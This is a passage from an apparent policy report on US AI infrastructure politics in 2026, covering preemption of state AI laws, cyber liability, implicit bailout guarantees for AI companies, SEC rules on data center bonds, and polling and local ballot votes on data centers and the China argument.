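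That case also drew support from both clean energy and oil and gas groups, which backed the bill. Opponents objected mainly to what would get built and how. Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator from Oregon, argued that more renewable power would not solve climate change if the law also promoted fossil fuels. He and his colleague Ron Wyden tried to add amendments, including a ban on data centers on public land, but the Senate passed the bill without amendments from rank-and-file members.

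### Overriding state AI laws

The China argument is weaker when companies use it against state laws on AI. These laws mostly set what developers must disclose, test or prevent. If a California law applies to services sold to Californians, an AI company that sells them cannot escape it by moving its data center to Texas. Repealing the law would also not make a Texas data center quicker to build.

Supporters of a federal override want a single national standard. In July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. In March 2026 the White House published its National AI Legislative Framework, which asked Congress to override state AI laws that put too heavy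 a burden on developers. The framework only makes recommendations and does not cancel any state law. The permitting act did not include the override, since none of the 12 topics in Mackenzie's outline concerns state rules for AI models.

Complying with fifty different sets of state rules could be expensive. A small developer might have to hire lawyers in several states, test a model in different ways or delay its release. These burdens could reduce the American lead if Chinese competitors avoided them, which they can do only where states cannot enforce the rules, for example against a developer abroad who merely posts a model's weights online. A Chinese company that sells its services in California is subject to California law too.

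Advocates of overriding state laws could support their case by naming one and showing how long it delayed a model or how much compliance cost. Even a strong example would be a better reason to change that law than to remove the others. Some state requirements may also protect the American lead, for instance by making developers improve their security against theft.

### New York's moratorium

The China argument applies more directly to New York's moratorium on new data centers than to a law on AI models, because the moratorium affects construction. But a national plan to override state AI laws would not necessarily override the moratorium. In his December 2025 executive order, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

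The permitting act does not lift the moratorium either. It changes federal reviews, federal lawsuits and the rules for interstate power lines. Under the act, FERC could approve a line across New York against the state's wishes, but that would not authorize a data center at the end of the line. To overturn a state's decision about building on private land, the federal government would have to win in court or get a new law through Congress.

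The case for overturning a state's ban depends on whether other states adopt bans too, since one state's ban mostly moves construction elsewhere in the country. If a dozen states with good power supplies adopted bans, developers would run short of alternatives and more projects would be delayed or go abroad, though not necessarily to China's benefit.

A temporary ban can also give officials time to decide who pays for power and water, where data centers may go and how much noise they may make. If clear rules lead to fewer lawsuits, developers may later recover some of the lost time. A ban that lawmakers keep renewing without writing rules has no such benefit. The federal government could offer states quicker grid connections or help with planning if they set an end date for the ban, which would damage political trust less than overruling them.

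### Liability for cyberattacks

Relief from liability has even less to do with construction. A November 2026 proposal to ease cyber liability raised the question of who should pay when AI contributes to an attack. A legal limit on what a developer owes would not supply a data center with power or chips. It could make the developer more profitable, and so help it raise money, by leaving more of the losses with hospitals, businesses and other victims.

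A limit on liability could also change a developer's behavior. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and removes a 1 percent chance that criminals will use a model to cause $5 billion of damage. The safeguard prevents $50 million in expected damage, so it is worth buying, and a developer liable for all the damage has a clear reason to buy it. If the law limits the developer's liability to $500 million, its expected cost without the safeguard is only $5 million, so it would save money by leaving the safeguard out.

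Supporters of relief have a better argument when liability discourages cyber defense. A developer that fears a lawsuit might refuse to let hospitals use its best model to find security flaws, or hesitate to report a flaw. American courts can also reach American developers much more easily than Chinese ones, so strict liability could leave users relying on foreign models whose makers are harder to sue.

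Both problems call for narrow protection. Lawmakers could shield companies that share information about flaws or follow a recognized security standard, while leaving careless companies fully liable. Broad relief would fit less well with the aim of staying ahead of China, because the risk of paying damages gives developers a reason to guard their models against misuse, and some of the same precautions make the models harder for a foreign government to steal.

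## Public credit and the expectation of rescue in 2026

Lenders sometimes treat a loan as if the government had guaranteed it, even though no law or promise commits the government to repay it. They expect officials to step in because the borrower's failure would hurt too many other people. This expectation is called an implicit guarantee. The government charges no fee for it, and the federal budget does not record it. By November 2026, a Democratic senator and a conservative columnist were both warning that AI companies might already have an implicit guarantee.

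### How an unwritten promise works

Lenders' expectation of a rescue can help bring one about. A lender who expects a rescue worries less about default, and so charges less interest and lends more. In the earlier example of a $10 billion loan, a lender who saw an even chance of rescue might charge about 7 percent, halfway between the rates with and without a federal guarantee. Cheaper credit leads to more borrowing. As the debts grow, more banks, insurers and pension funds would lose money if the borrowers failed, which gives officials a stronger reason to keep the borrowers from failing.

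The best-known case is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy American home loans from banks. Their bonds stated that the US government did not guarantee them, but investors expected a rescue anyway and lent to them at rates only slightly above the government's own. When the companies were close to collapse in 2008, the government took control of them and eventually put in about $190 billion. The bondholders got their money back, while the shareholders lost almost everything.

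In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Adam Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, suggested that investors in AI may be counting on a rescue like those of 2008. He wrote that lenders often finance AI's expansion through separate companies that hide who would bear the losses. That secrecy could make a rescue more likely, because officials who cannot tell which lenders a failure would ruin may decide it is safer to protect them all.

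Schiff wants Congress to say now that it will not pay for a rescue. The White House said much the same in November 2025, but such promises are easy to break. Schiff recalls that officials called the mortgage problem contained, then begged Congress for an industry-wide bailout in 2008. He also proposes that regulators deal with risk and debt before a crisis. This would probably do more to discourage lenders from expecting a rescue, because a refusal is more believable if a failure would do less damage.

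### What would show that lenders expect a rescue

If lenders expect the government to protect AI companies, those companies should have lower borrowing costs than other borrowers with equally weak finances. Those costs should also fall when an official hints at help and rise when one rules it out. For instance, if lenders were counting on a rescue before David Sacks ruled one out, borrowing costs for the riskiest AI builders should then have risen relative to those of similar borrowers in other industries. Credit ratings could also reflect expected government support, since rating agencies already estimate how much it strengthens some banks.

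Share prices are a poor test of whether investors expect a rescue, because a rescue can repay lenders and leave shareholders with nothing, as Fannie Mae's did. Share prices also move for many other reasons.

Schiff cites no data on borrowing costs to support his suspicion, and there is some evidence against it. When Horowitz wrote his article about a possible bailout in 2027, credit markets linked to AI were showing signs of trouble, and lenders who were sure of a rescue would have little reason to worry. Lenders may still expect help for the largest companies, or think that help is possible but unlikely. Either belief would lower borrowing costs somewhat.

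### What the government has done

| Federal action | Kind of help | Public money at risk | Effect on the expectation of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to restart a Three Mile Island reactor, November 2025 | Federal credit | $1 billion | Small, because the plant could sell its power to other customers |
| SEC staff letter on data center bonds, July 2026 | Regulatory favor | None directly | Some, if it leads to more borrowing |
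| Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, under discussion in 2026 | Equity | None so far | Large, because officials would have an investment to protect |
| Pressure to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, November 2026 | Informal intervention | None | Possibly large, as a signal to lenders |

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the government has already started bailing out AI companies. It defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, but its examples include tax credits, export promotion and the government's own use of AI, which also benefit healthy companies. None of the actions in the table is a bailout in Block's sense either, because none supported a company about to fail.

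The Three Mile Island loan helps pay for the restart of a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania that will supply power for Microsoft's data centers. The reactor, which ran until 2019, is next to the one that partly melted down in 1979. Its 835 MW capacity could power about four sites the size of Abilene as it was in December 2025. The loan therefore helps increase the supply of electricity, which American developers are short of.

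It is less clear that the restart needed public money. The owner, Constellation Energy, had announced the project and a 20-year contract with Microsoft in September 2024, 14 months before the loan. A profitable company with such a contract should be able to borrow privately. The loan probably lowered Constellation's costs rather than causing the restart, so it is better evidence of a subsidy than of a shortage of credit.

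An executive order from July 2025 could lead to much broader help. According to the AI Now Institute, it requires the commerce secretary to launch a program of financial support for qualifying data centers, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and purchase commitments. Trump had therefore listed loan guarantees for data centers as an option more than three months before his officials said they were not considering a backstop. Congress controls federal spending and could attach conditions to this money or forbid it.

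### Easier rules for data center bonds

In July 2026 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, made it easier to borrow against finished data centers through securitization. In a securitization, the owner moves its buildings into a separate company, which sells bonds and repays them from the tenants' rent. Sales of data center bonds grew from $2.4 billion in 2020 to $15.5 billion in 2025, according to CRE Daily's *SEC Loosens Securitization Rules for Data Center Bonds*. The 2025 total was less than 4 percent of what the hyperscalers invested that year.

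After 2008, Congress and regulators placed new requirements on securitization because banks had sold bonds backed by bad mortgages and kept little of the risk. According to Akin Gump's *SEC Staff Guidance Clarifies the Exchange Act ABS Analysis* (2026), it had been unclear from the start of the market whether those requirements covered data center securitizations. The law firm Latham & Watkins asked the SEC about this on July 23, and six days later the staff agreed that the requirements did not cover certain deals.

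This is only the staff's opinion, although news reports called it an exemption. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *Data centre securitisation*, the commissioners did not vote on it and it has no legal force. It applies when the company selling the bonds owns the data centers directly. Alston & Bird (2026) warn that it does not cover bonds backed by a mortgage on a single property.

For the deals it covers, the sellers no longer have to:

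- keep a share of the risk themselves
- report when investors demand that they buy back assets
- file the findings of outside firms that checked the assets
- avoid, for a year, transactions that create serious conflicts of interest with the investors

Latham & Watkins argued that a data center does not turn into cash over a fixed period the way a car loan does as the driver repays it. The building still exists after the bonds are repaid and may have gained value. The staff agreed with the conclusion but, as Dechert notes, gave no reasons of their own. The argument is sound for land, buildings and grid connections but much weaker for chips, which could be obsolete before a long bond falls due.

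The relief may change little at first. The old rule required sellers to keep 5 percent of the risk, but they typically hold about 30 percent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Secures SEC Relief for Data Center Securitizations*. In Advisor Perspectives' *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (2026), one of the firm's partners said the bonds could not get strong credit ratings if sellers held less. Investors already demand more protection than the old rule required. But investors who expected a rescue would demand less, and the 5 percent minimum would no longer stop sellers from keeping almost nothing. The staff also removed some of the reporting that could help officials see who holds the risk.

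### Government stakes in AI companies

Trump began to talk about public ownership of AI companies in June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that Trump called it a "partnership" and that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, was also open to partial government ownership. Altman's reported proposal for 5 percent stakes followed in July. According to Moon, the shares would go to US sovereign funds, which are government-owned investment funds. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that when TIME asked Trump in the autumn about stakes in the two companies, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

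Such stakes would not be unusual for this administration. By December it had acquired shares in 41 companies, from small mining firms to the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump had also reportedly raised the idea of investing in Nvidia. Critics told CBS News that the holdings could create conflicts of interest. A stake in Nvidia would be a clear example, because the government decides which chips the company may sell to China.

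Whether a government stake subsidizes a company depends on how the government gets the shares. If it buys new shares, the company receives public money that it can spend on data centers. If the company gives the government shares, as in Altman's reported proposal, taxpayers put in nothing and gain if the company does well, so the gift is closer to a tax than to a subsidy.

Even a gift of shares could create an implicit guarantee. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion gives the government 5 percent of its shares. If the company then gets into trouble, the government stands to lose $50 billion of public wealth and may spend more than that trying to save the company. Lenders would understand this and might charge the company lower interest from the day it handed over the shares. The government could limit the effect by giving the shares to an independent fund with no power to help the companies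 it invests in.

### The White House and Nvidia

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, and returned 11 days later, although Nvidia had said it did not intend to take him back. AI companies lost $500 billion in market value in the first six days of the crisis, according to Schiff. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* that by the end of the following week, the technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index had lost all its gains for the year.

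Trump joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang's return, according to a Semafor report described in Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. The board then voted unanimously to reinstate him, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 percent on November 23. That day Trump said of the directors, "I convinced them. I made the deal," according to ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026). The White House said he had been "totally involved".

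Nvidia confirmed only part of this. The board said it had received "input from senior levels" of the government and was therefore confident that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. It did not say that Trump had changed its mind, and the fall in the share price gave the directors a separate reason to do so. But the assurance was a form of public help, and the government gave it while federal authorities were investigating Nvidia's business practices. Senators from both parties asked which officials had provided it and what they had told the board.

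The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure Nvidia's board. This 1950 law lets the president make companies put national security orders ahead of commercial ones. One official said it could force Nvidia to do more military work, which would have cut its profits (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The Pentagon replied that the discussions "never happened". The Post's three sources and the official who denied the story to Newsweek were all anonymous, so it remains unclear who is right. In the Post's account, officials would have used the law as a threat, while OpenAI had wanted the government to use it to fund suppliers.

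Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reported that some people saw the episode as the first government bailout of the AI industry. Sanders and the former labor secretary Robert Reich warned that it could lead to a taxpayer-funded one. The government provided no money, and Nvidia was in no danger of missing its debt payments, so it was not a bailout in the usual sense. But the White House had helped to reverse a company's decision after the stock market fell. When a reporter asked Trump whether the fall had influenced him, he said, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term" (Gioino, *'Totally involved'*, 2026). CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* also reported that officials were worried about the economy.

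A lender could reasonably conclude that a president who acts to restore one company's chief executive would do more if several companies were about to go bankrupt. But a large rescue, unlike a phone call, would probably need a vote in Congress. The jump in Nvidia's shares does not show that investors expect a rescue, because many of them wanted Huang to run the company. Even a fall in other AI companies' borrowing costs that day would be hard to interpret, since many of them depend on Nvidia for chips and money.

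Cook reports that the administration also worried that Huang's absence could hold the United States back in its technology race with China. This extends the China argument from data centers to a single executive. The argument is an odd one to make about Huang, because he is the best-known critic of the export controls that keep China short of chips.

### Whether a crash would hand China the lead

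Officials who wanted to rescue AI companies could argue that a crash would stop American construction while China's continued. Cytera (2026) takes this danger seriously in *The AI Financial Fault Line*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. He compares how the two countries pay for AI.

Building AI in the United States depends on private investors and, increasingly, on suppliers that finance their own customers. In one deal that Cytera describes, Nvidia agreed to guarantee as much as $105 billion of the lease and power payments for OpenAI's data center in Ohio, in exchange for OpenAI's promise to buy Nvidia's chips. The deal suggests that large projects can get guarantees without the government, but it also concentrates risk in Nvidia. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could lose sales and have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time, which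 would increase the pressure on officials to rescue it.

China relies more on state funds, state banks and local governments. Cytera expects these to keep paying for favored projects through a long slump, when private investors would stop. The same system also wastes money on duplicate projects and keeps weak ones alive. Many local governments are already deep in debt. Cytera concludes that a crash in the West would not automatically make China the winner, because China would still lack the best chips and the machines to make them.

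The size of the American lead supports him. On the figures given earlier, the United States should have about 29 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and Chinese companies just under 4 million, including those they rent abroad. Suppose American companies then bought no chips and retired a quarter of those 29 million each year, while China added a million a year, slightly more than Huawei's 2026 output. Both countries would have about 7 million after three years. But if American purchases only fell by half, to 8.5 million a year, they would still more than replace the 7 million or so that wore out, and the lead would remain large. China could catch up faster if it solved its memory shortage. A crash would therefore give China the lead only if it stopped nearly all American purchases for years or coincided with a Chinese breakthrough.

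### Saving companies or saving data centers

A company can fail without its data centers closing. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. Several went bankrupt when the boom ended, including Global Crossing and WorldCom in 2002. New owners bought the cables cheaply, and the cables later carried much of the growth in internet traffic.

A data center could be sold to a foreign buyer if its owner went bankrupt, but the US government can review such sales. In 2003, the Hong Kong company Hutchison Whampoa withdrew from a joint bid for the bankrupt Global Crossing after American officials raised security concerns, so the government did not have to rescue Global Crossing to keep Hutchison from buying into it.

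The comparison with fiber has an important weakness, because cable lasts for decades and AI chips last only three to six years. A site that stood idle for two years during a court case could lose a third to two-thirds of its chips' useful life.

But a data center can keep running after its owner goes bankrupt. Electricity takes less than 10 percent of an American site's revenue, and would take less than 20 percent if rental prices halved. A new owner who had bought the chips cheaply could keep running them at prices that were too low for the previous owner. Those lower prices would help American companies that use AI, but they would also make the next site harder to finance.

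The end of new construction would be the more lasting loss. Chip factories and turbine makers might cancel their expansions, and skilled crews would find other work. Cytera warns that China could keep gaining industrial experience while its competitors paused. Repaying a failed company's lenders would do little to prevent this, because the money would cover existing buildings and would not create customers for new ones. The government could do more by ordering equipment from the suppliers or buying computing power it needs.

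Anyone who believes a crash would help China also has a reason to want less risky borrowing now. Cytera proposes that regulators make companies disclose the guarantees and investments that tie suppliers to their customers. He also wants banks and large investors to test whether their projects could survive lower rental prices, faster-aging chips, higher power costs and customers who fail to pay.

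## How the public answers the China argument

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, at least to some degree, and most oppose a data center near their homes. Advocates of building AI in the United States cite the first finding, and their opponents cite the second. Neither shows whether people want more data centers in the country as a whole or would pay to rescue the companies that build them. Polls often mix these four questions, although people answer them very differently.

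### Support for staying ahead of China

In June 2026, 43 percent of US adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34 percent thought it somewhat important, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 people. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 percent against 34), and people aged 65 and older were far more likely to do so than people under 30 (56 percent against 26).

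RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports stronger support. Such differences depend partly on which answers a pollster combines, since Pew's 43 percent rises to 77 percent when it includes people who chose "somewhat". RAND also notes that Americans readily use Chinese technology. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, its chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores.

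Competition with China seems to matter less to the public than other goals for AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from the polling center AP-NORC, covers a September survey that asked 2,140 adults what the government's priorities for AI should be. About eight in ten gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, and about as many did so for protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half gave high importance to competing with China, the lowest figure in Ortutay and Sanders's Associated Press report, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

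Large majorities also accept slower progress in exchange for safety. In September, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 percent put speed first.

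*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September Politico poll that mentioned losing to a rival. People were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China leading in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33 percent. The China argument therefore changes some minds about the pace of AI, though people asked a question twice may also guess which answer the pollster expects to change.

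Many people do not believe that America has the AI lead they are told it must keep. Pew found that 36 percent of adults thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. The figures on computing power and on the best models indicate that the United States is ahead. The false belief that China leads could make warnings about China more persuasive, or it could make building another American data center seem pointless. Pew's results do not show which effect is stronger.

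### Data centers in general and data centers nearby

People are more willing to have data centers elsewhere in the country than in their own town. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026), an analysis of the year's polls and local votes, cites a Stockton University survey of New Jersey voters. They split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, while 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Opposition was therefore 25 points higher for their own town than for the country, and the voters who make up that difference can accept the whole argument about China and still want the data center built somewhere else.

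Other surveys find less support even for data centers in general. By June 2026 a plurality of Americans wanted construction to stop (Draeger, 2026, *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*). In August ITIF, a think tank that considers data centers essential to American leadership in AI, published a poll in which data centers were the least popular form of development.

Estimates of local opposition range from about half of adults to three quarters of voters. Gallup's March survey found that 71 percent opposed a local AI data center, while Fortune (2026) reports that 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has not exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centers rose from 49 percent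 in February and March to 61 percent later in the year. The earlier figure is 22 points lower than Gallup's from almost the same time.

Wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Gallup asked about an "AI data center", and only about 2 percent of people took neither side. In an Economist/YouGov survey that Draeger cites, 60 percent were opposed, 24 percent were in favor and 16 percent took neither side. A survey from Harvard's Salata Institute gave a milder result still. On its scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, above petrochemical plants (0.37) but below car factories (0.57) and online retailers' warehouses (0.61).

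The rise in Annenberg's figure is better evidence than any single percentage because the same organization asked about the same thing twice. By election day, exit polls for NBC and CBS both found that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community. Lundry reports that the CBS figure was 87 percent among Democrats and 62 percent among Republicans, so most Republicans were opposed too, even though their party is more concerned about China.

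### Which arguments persuade

The Rainey Center, a think tank whose poll reports include advice on winning support for data centers, has tested the China argument in two surveys of registered voters. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,010 voters on May 15–18. They read eight arguments for data centers, one at a time, and said whether each made them more or less likely to support construction. Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026) describes a survey of another 1,017 voters on July 14–15. They saw arguments in pairs, nine in all, and chose one from each pair.

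| Argument for data centers | Net gain in support, May | Share of pairings won, July |
|---|---|---|
| They recycle water, and critics have spread falsehoods | +37 points | 57 percent |
| They create blue-collar jobs that companies cannot move abroad | +35 points | 65 percent |
| AI can keep prices low | +33 points | 57 percent |
| AI will keep the economy growing | +31 points | 60 percent |
| Without them, China will win the AI arms race | +30 points | 40 percent |
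| People need them for everyday things such as streaming and email | +26 points | 34 percent |
| Without them, Americans' data will end up in China | +24 points | 39 percent |

The China arguments look fairly strong in May and weak in July mainly because the two tests measure different things. In May, voters heard only one side, and people who already liked data centers could say every argument made them more supportive. All eight arguments scored well, including one about lower property taxes (+36). In July, every pairing had a winner and a loser, so the average argument had to win half the time. A 40 percent share means voters usually preferred the other argument, not that the China argument put them off. The results are compatible if many voters accept China as a reason but few would put it first.

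The Rainey Center says that all three national-security arguments came last in July, but only two of them concern China, and the third is about everyday uses.

The argument about data storage is the most literal form of the displacement premise. Its May wording was that data centers not built in America "will have to be built in China", where the government could see people's family photos and passwords. That is false, because a blocked American project can move to another state or a friendly country. The argument did worst of all the arguments in May, and in July it lost most of its pairings among every group of voters, including Republicans. Yet 66 percent of voters in the May survey thought it extremely or very important to keep Americans' personal data out of data centers in China and other adversary countries. One explanation is that people fear Chinese access to their data but do not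 believe that refusing a local data center would cause it.

The people who make the argument may also weaken it. In the July survey, voters were most willing to listen to family members, farmers and landowners, and small business owners, while every institution did poorly as a messenger. The warnings about China come mainly from federal officials and the leaders of AI companies, and Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in those company leaders. Few towns have someone who can talk about Chinese computing power as credibly as a local electrician can talk about jobs.

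### What a forced choice measures

In some polls, people must choose between competing with China and protecting their own community. The Center Square's *Poll*, an article from an American news service, reports one such poll. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 registered voters online or by text message on June 1–4, 2026. As the article describes the question, 54 percent said that more data centers were not worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure. Another 29 percent said that building more was important for national security and competing with China, and 17 percent were unsure. Trump voters chose the first answer over the second by 44 percent to 41, and Harris voters did so by 63 percent to 19.

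The survey doesn't show that "only 29% thought it was important for national security", as Mike Noble, who runs the polling firm, concluded. Voters who believed both statements had to pick one, so those who picked the local strain could still have believed in the security benefit. Suppose 60 percent of voters think data centers matter for competing with China, but half of those voters think the local strain matters more. Only 30 percent would then choose the answer about China, which is almost exactly Noble's result.

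Forced-choice questions also rarely offer two equal sides. This one set specific harms to the voter's own area against a general benefit to the country. A choice between "a small increase in electricity use" and "letting China control AI" would probably have produced a very different result.

The Rainey Center's May survey used wording that favored the China argument. Before asking the question, the center told voters that if the United States did not build enough data centers, technology companies "may build them in other countries, including China". Still, 48 percent wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if that meant more building overseas, while 28 percent wanted to make building in America easier. That 20-point gap was up from 10 points in February. Republicans split evenly, at 39 percent each, while Democrats and independents chose local concerns by more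 than 30 points.

This result suggests that many voters either doubt that blocked projects go to China or would accept it if they did. We can't tell which, because the answer they chose mentioned "overseas" and not China. The same voters also ranked seven priorities for data center policy. Only 10 percent put beating China first, while 36 percent put it last. Random ranking would have put each item first about 14 percent of the time.

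A forced-choice poll question can also present national security as a reason for caution. TIME reported that in a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors caution with AI, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter worried about China had a good reason to choose it.

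A fairer test would describe the same data center to two random halves of a sample and mention China to only one half. Any difference in support would measure the argument's effect without asking respondents to rank it against their electricity bills.

### Judging the AI industry

University of Virginia researchers ran a randomized experiment on a related question, why people dislike data centers more than other large facilities. The experiment, summarized in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), compared reactions to a data center with reactions to a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant and a landfill. People judged the other three on their own advantages and drawbacks, but when they judged a data center, they were "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". The summary does not give the size of the difference.

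If the researchers are right, quieter fans and recycled water can have only a limited effect. The Salata Institute's results fit their explanation fairly well. Two thirds of its survey respondents expected a data center to raise electricity prices, but the institute found that they were also weighing other factors.

The finding is a particular problem for the China argument, which uses AI's power as a reason to accept a data center. People who fear AI may see that power as a reason to refuse. In the Rainey Center's May survey, 60 percent of voters expected AI to destroy jobs and only 19 percent expected it to create them. Telling those voters that a site will help America build stronger AI could confirm their fears. The institute at Virginia that reported the finding takes the rivalry with China seriously, and calls the race to the frontier of AI "the arms race of the 21st century".

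Safety rules might reassure these voters more than talk of a race with China. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11. Asked about a data center in their community with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent would keep it out and 21 percent would allow it. With safety rules attached, opposition fell to 38 percent and support rose to 47 percent. The institute calls this "majority support", but 47 percent is a plurality.

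The institute also reports that 72 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans would accept a data center with safety rules. Those figures fit a question in which voters compared a data center under safety rules with an unregulated one and preferred the first by 74 percent to 6. They cannot come from the question that only 47 percent of all voters answered favorably. A preference for a regulated data center over an unregulated one is weak evidence of whether people want a data center at all.

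Even the 19-point fall probably overstates what real rules would achieve. The institute campaigns for such rules, its question compared a bad version of the project with a better one, and the answers had no consequences for respondents. But some fall is plausible, given how many people want safety standards. AI companies have cited competition with China as a reason to remove rules on AI models. If removing those rules makes people more hostile to the industry, and people judge data centers by how they feel about the industry, then removing them could make it harder to win public support for data centers.

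### Projects that opposition has stopped

Beyond what appears in polls, public opposition has stalled or blocked data center projects worth more than $100 billion, according to the National Security Institute. That is about a seventh of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026, although a project's cost is usually spread over several years. The total includes both canceled projects and projects that may still go ahead.

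It is often unclear whether residents stopped a project or it was failing for other reasons. In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, published in February, Clark and Halsey (2026) wrote that community opposition was halting projects, but that old power grids and slow connections to them were a far greater risk to the building boom. Opposition has grown since then, so their comparison may no longer hold. A delay from either cause can make the other worse. For example, a project that waits years for power gives its opponents time to organize.

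In California's San Gabriel Valley, voters banned data centers in June 2026, even though the investment firm HMC StratCap had withdrawn its proposal for one in March. No organized group campaigned against the ban. Governing quotes the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, as saying afterwards that the area would lose jobs, investment and tax revenue to "neighboring areas or other states". That warning was about losing business to other Americans. A company choosing between sites would see the competition the same way, but the warning gives residents who care about China no reason to change their vote.

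### The votes of November 3

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers. CNBC counted 41 that would restrict construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the industry lost 40 of them. Lundry, who built an online tracker of the measures, counted 47 and found that the side favoring restrictions won 46. In both counts, the only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected an independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects.

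| Kind of measure in Lundry's count | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81 percent |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79 percent |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78 percent |
| Moratoriums and pauses, all in Maine | 7 | 74 percent |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71 percent |
| Rules on procedure that do not mention data centers | 5 | 51 percent |
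| A bond that a very large data center must post before it gets a tax break | 1 | 87 percent |

Voters were more restrictive when the ballot named data centers or a particular project. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn four decisions that had opened roughly 546 acres of rural land to data centers, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. In Ashville, Ohio, a similar share rejected the village's agreement with EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant. Residents of Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a site of up to 1.4 GW, voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project.

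In 13 of Lundry's 47 measures, a yes vote meant allowing a data center, and all 13 failed. Where a yes vote meant restricting data centers, the restriction nearly always passed. The wording of the ballots therefore doesn't explain the results, even though people who are unsure about a measure sometimes vote no to keep things as they are.

But the voters are a poor sample of the country. About 260,000 people voted on these measures, far less than 1 percent of the turnout in a normal midterm election. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures. More than half began as citizens' petitions (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so the votes were held largely where opponents were already organized. The national exit polls are better evidence of how common the opposition is, and the local votes show that people will act on it.

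### What the votes say about China

None of the ballots that Lundry, Mahoney and Stanciuc describe asked about China. The results show that where voters had heard the argument, it did not outweigh their objections to local data centers. In places without an organized campaign for the data center, many voters may never have heard the argument.

A voter can also consistently believe that computing power decides national strength and vote against a local data center. A 100 MW data center would account for only 0.2 percent of the 50 GW that Anthropic expects American AI to need by 2028. One town's refusal therefore barely affects the national total, while a town that hosts a data center bears the noise, traffic and possible cost. This is a familiar public goods problem, in which each town would like the country to have the data centers but would prefer another town to host them.

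Supporters of building at home are right that local votes can reduce national data center capacity if enough communities reason this way. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. Those states include Texas, where Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after campaigning for a moratorium. Supporters would still have to show that China gains from the reduction.

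Voters also seem to want the decision made locally. In the Rainey Center's May survey, 48 percent said the community should have the main say through a public vote, and only 9 percent chose the federal government. People who appeal to national rivalry treat a data center as a national matter, a view few of these voters accept.

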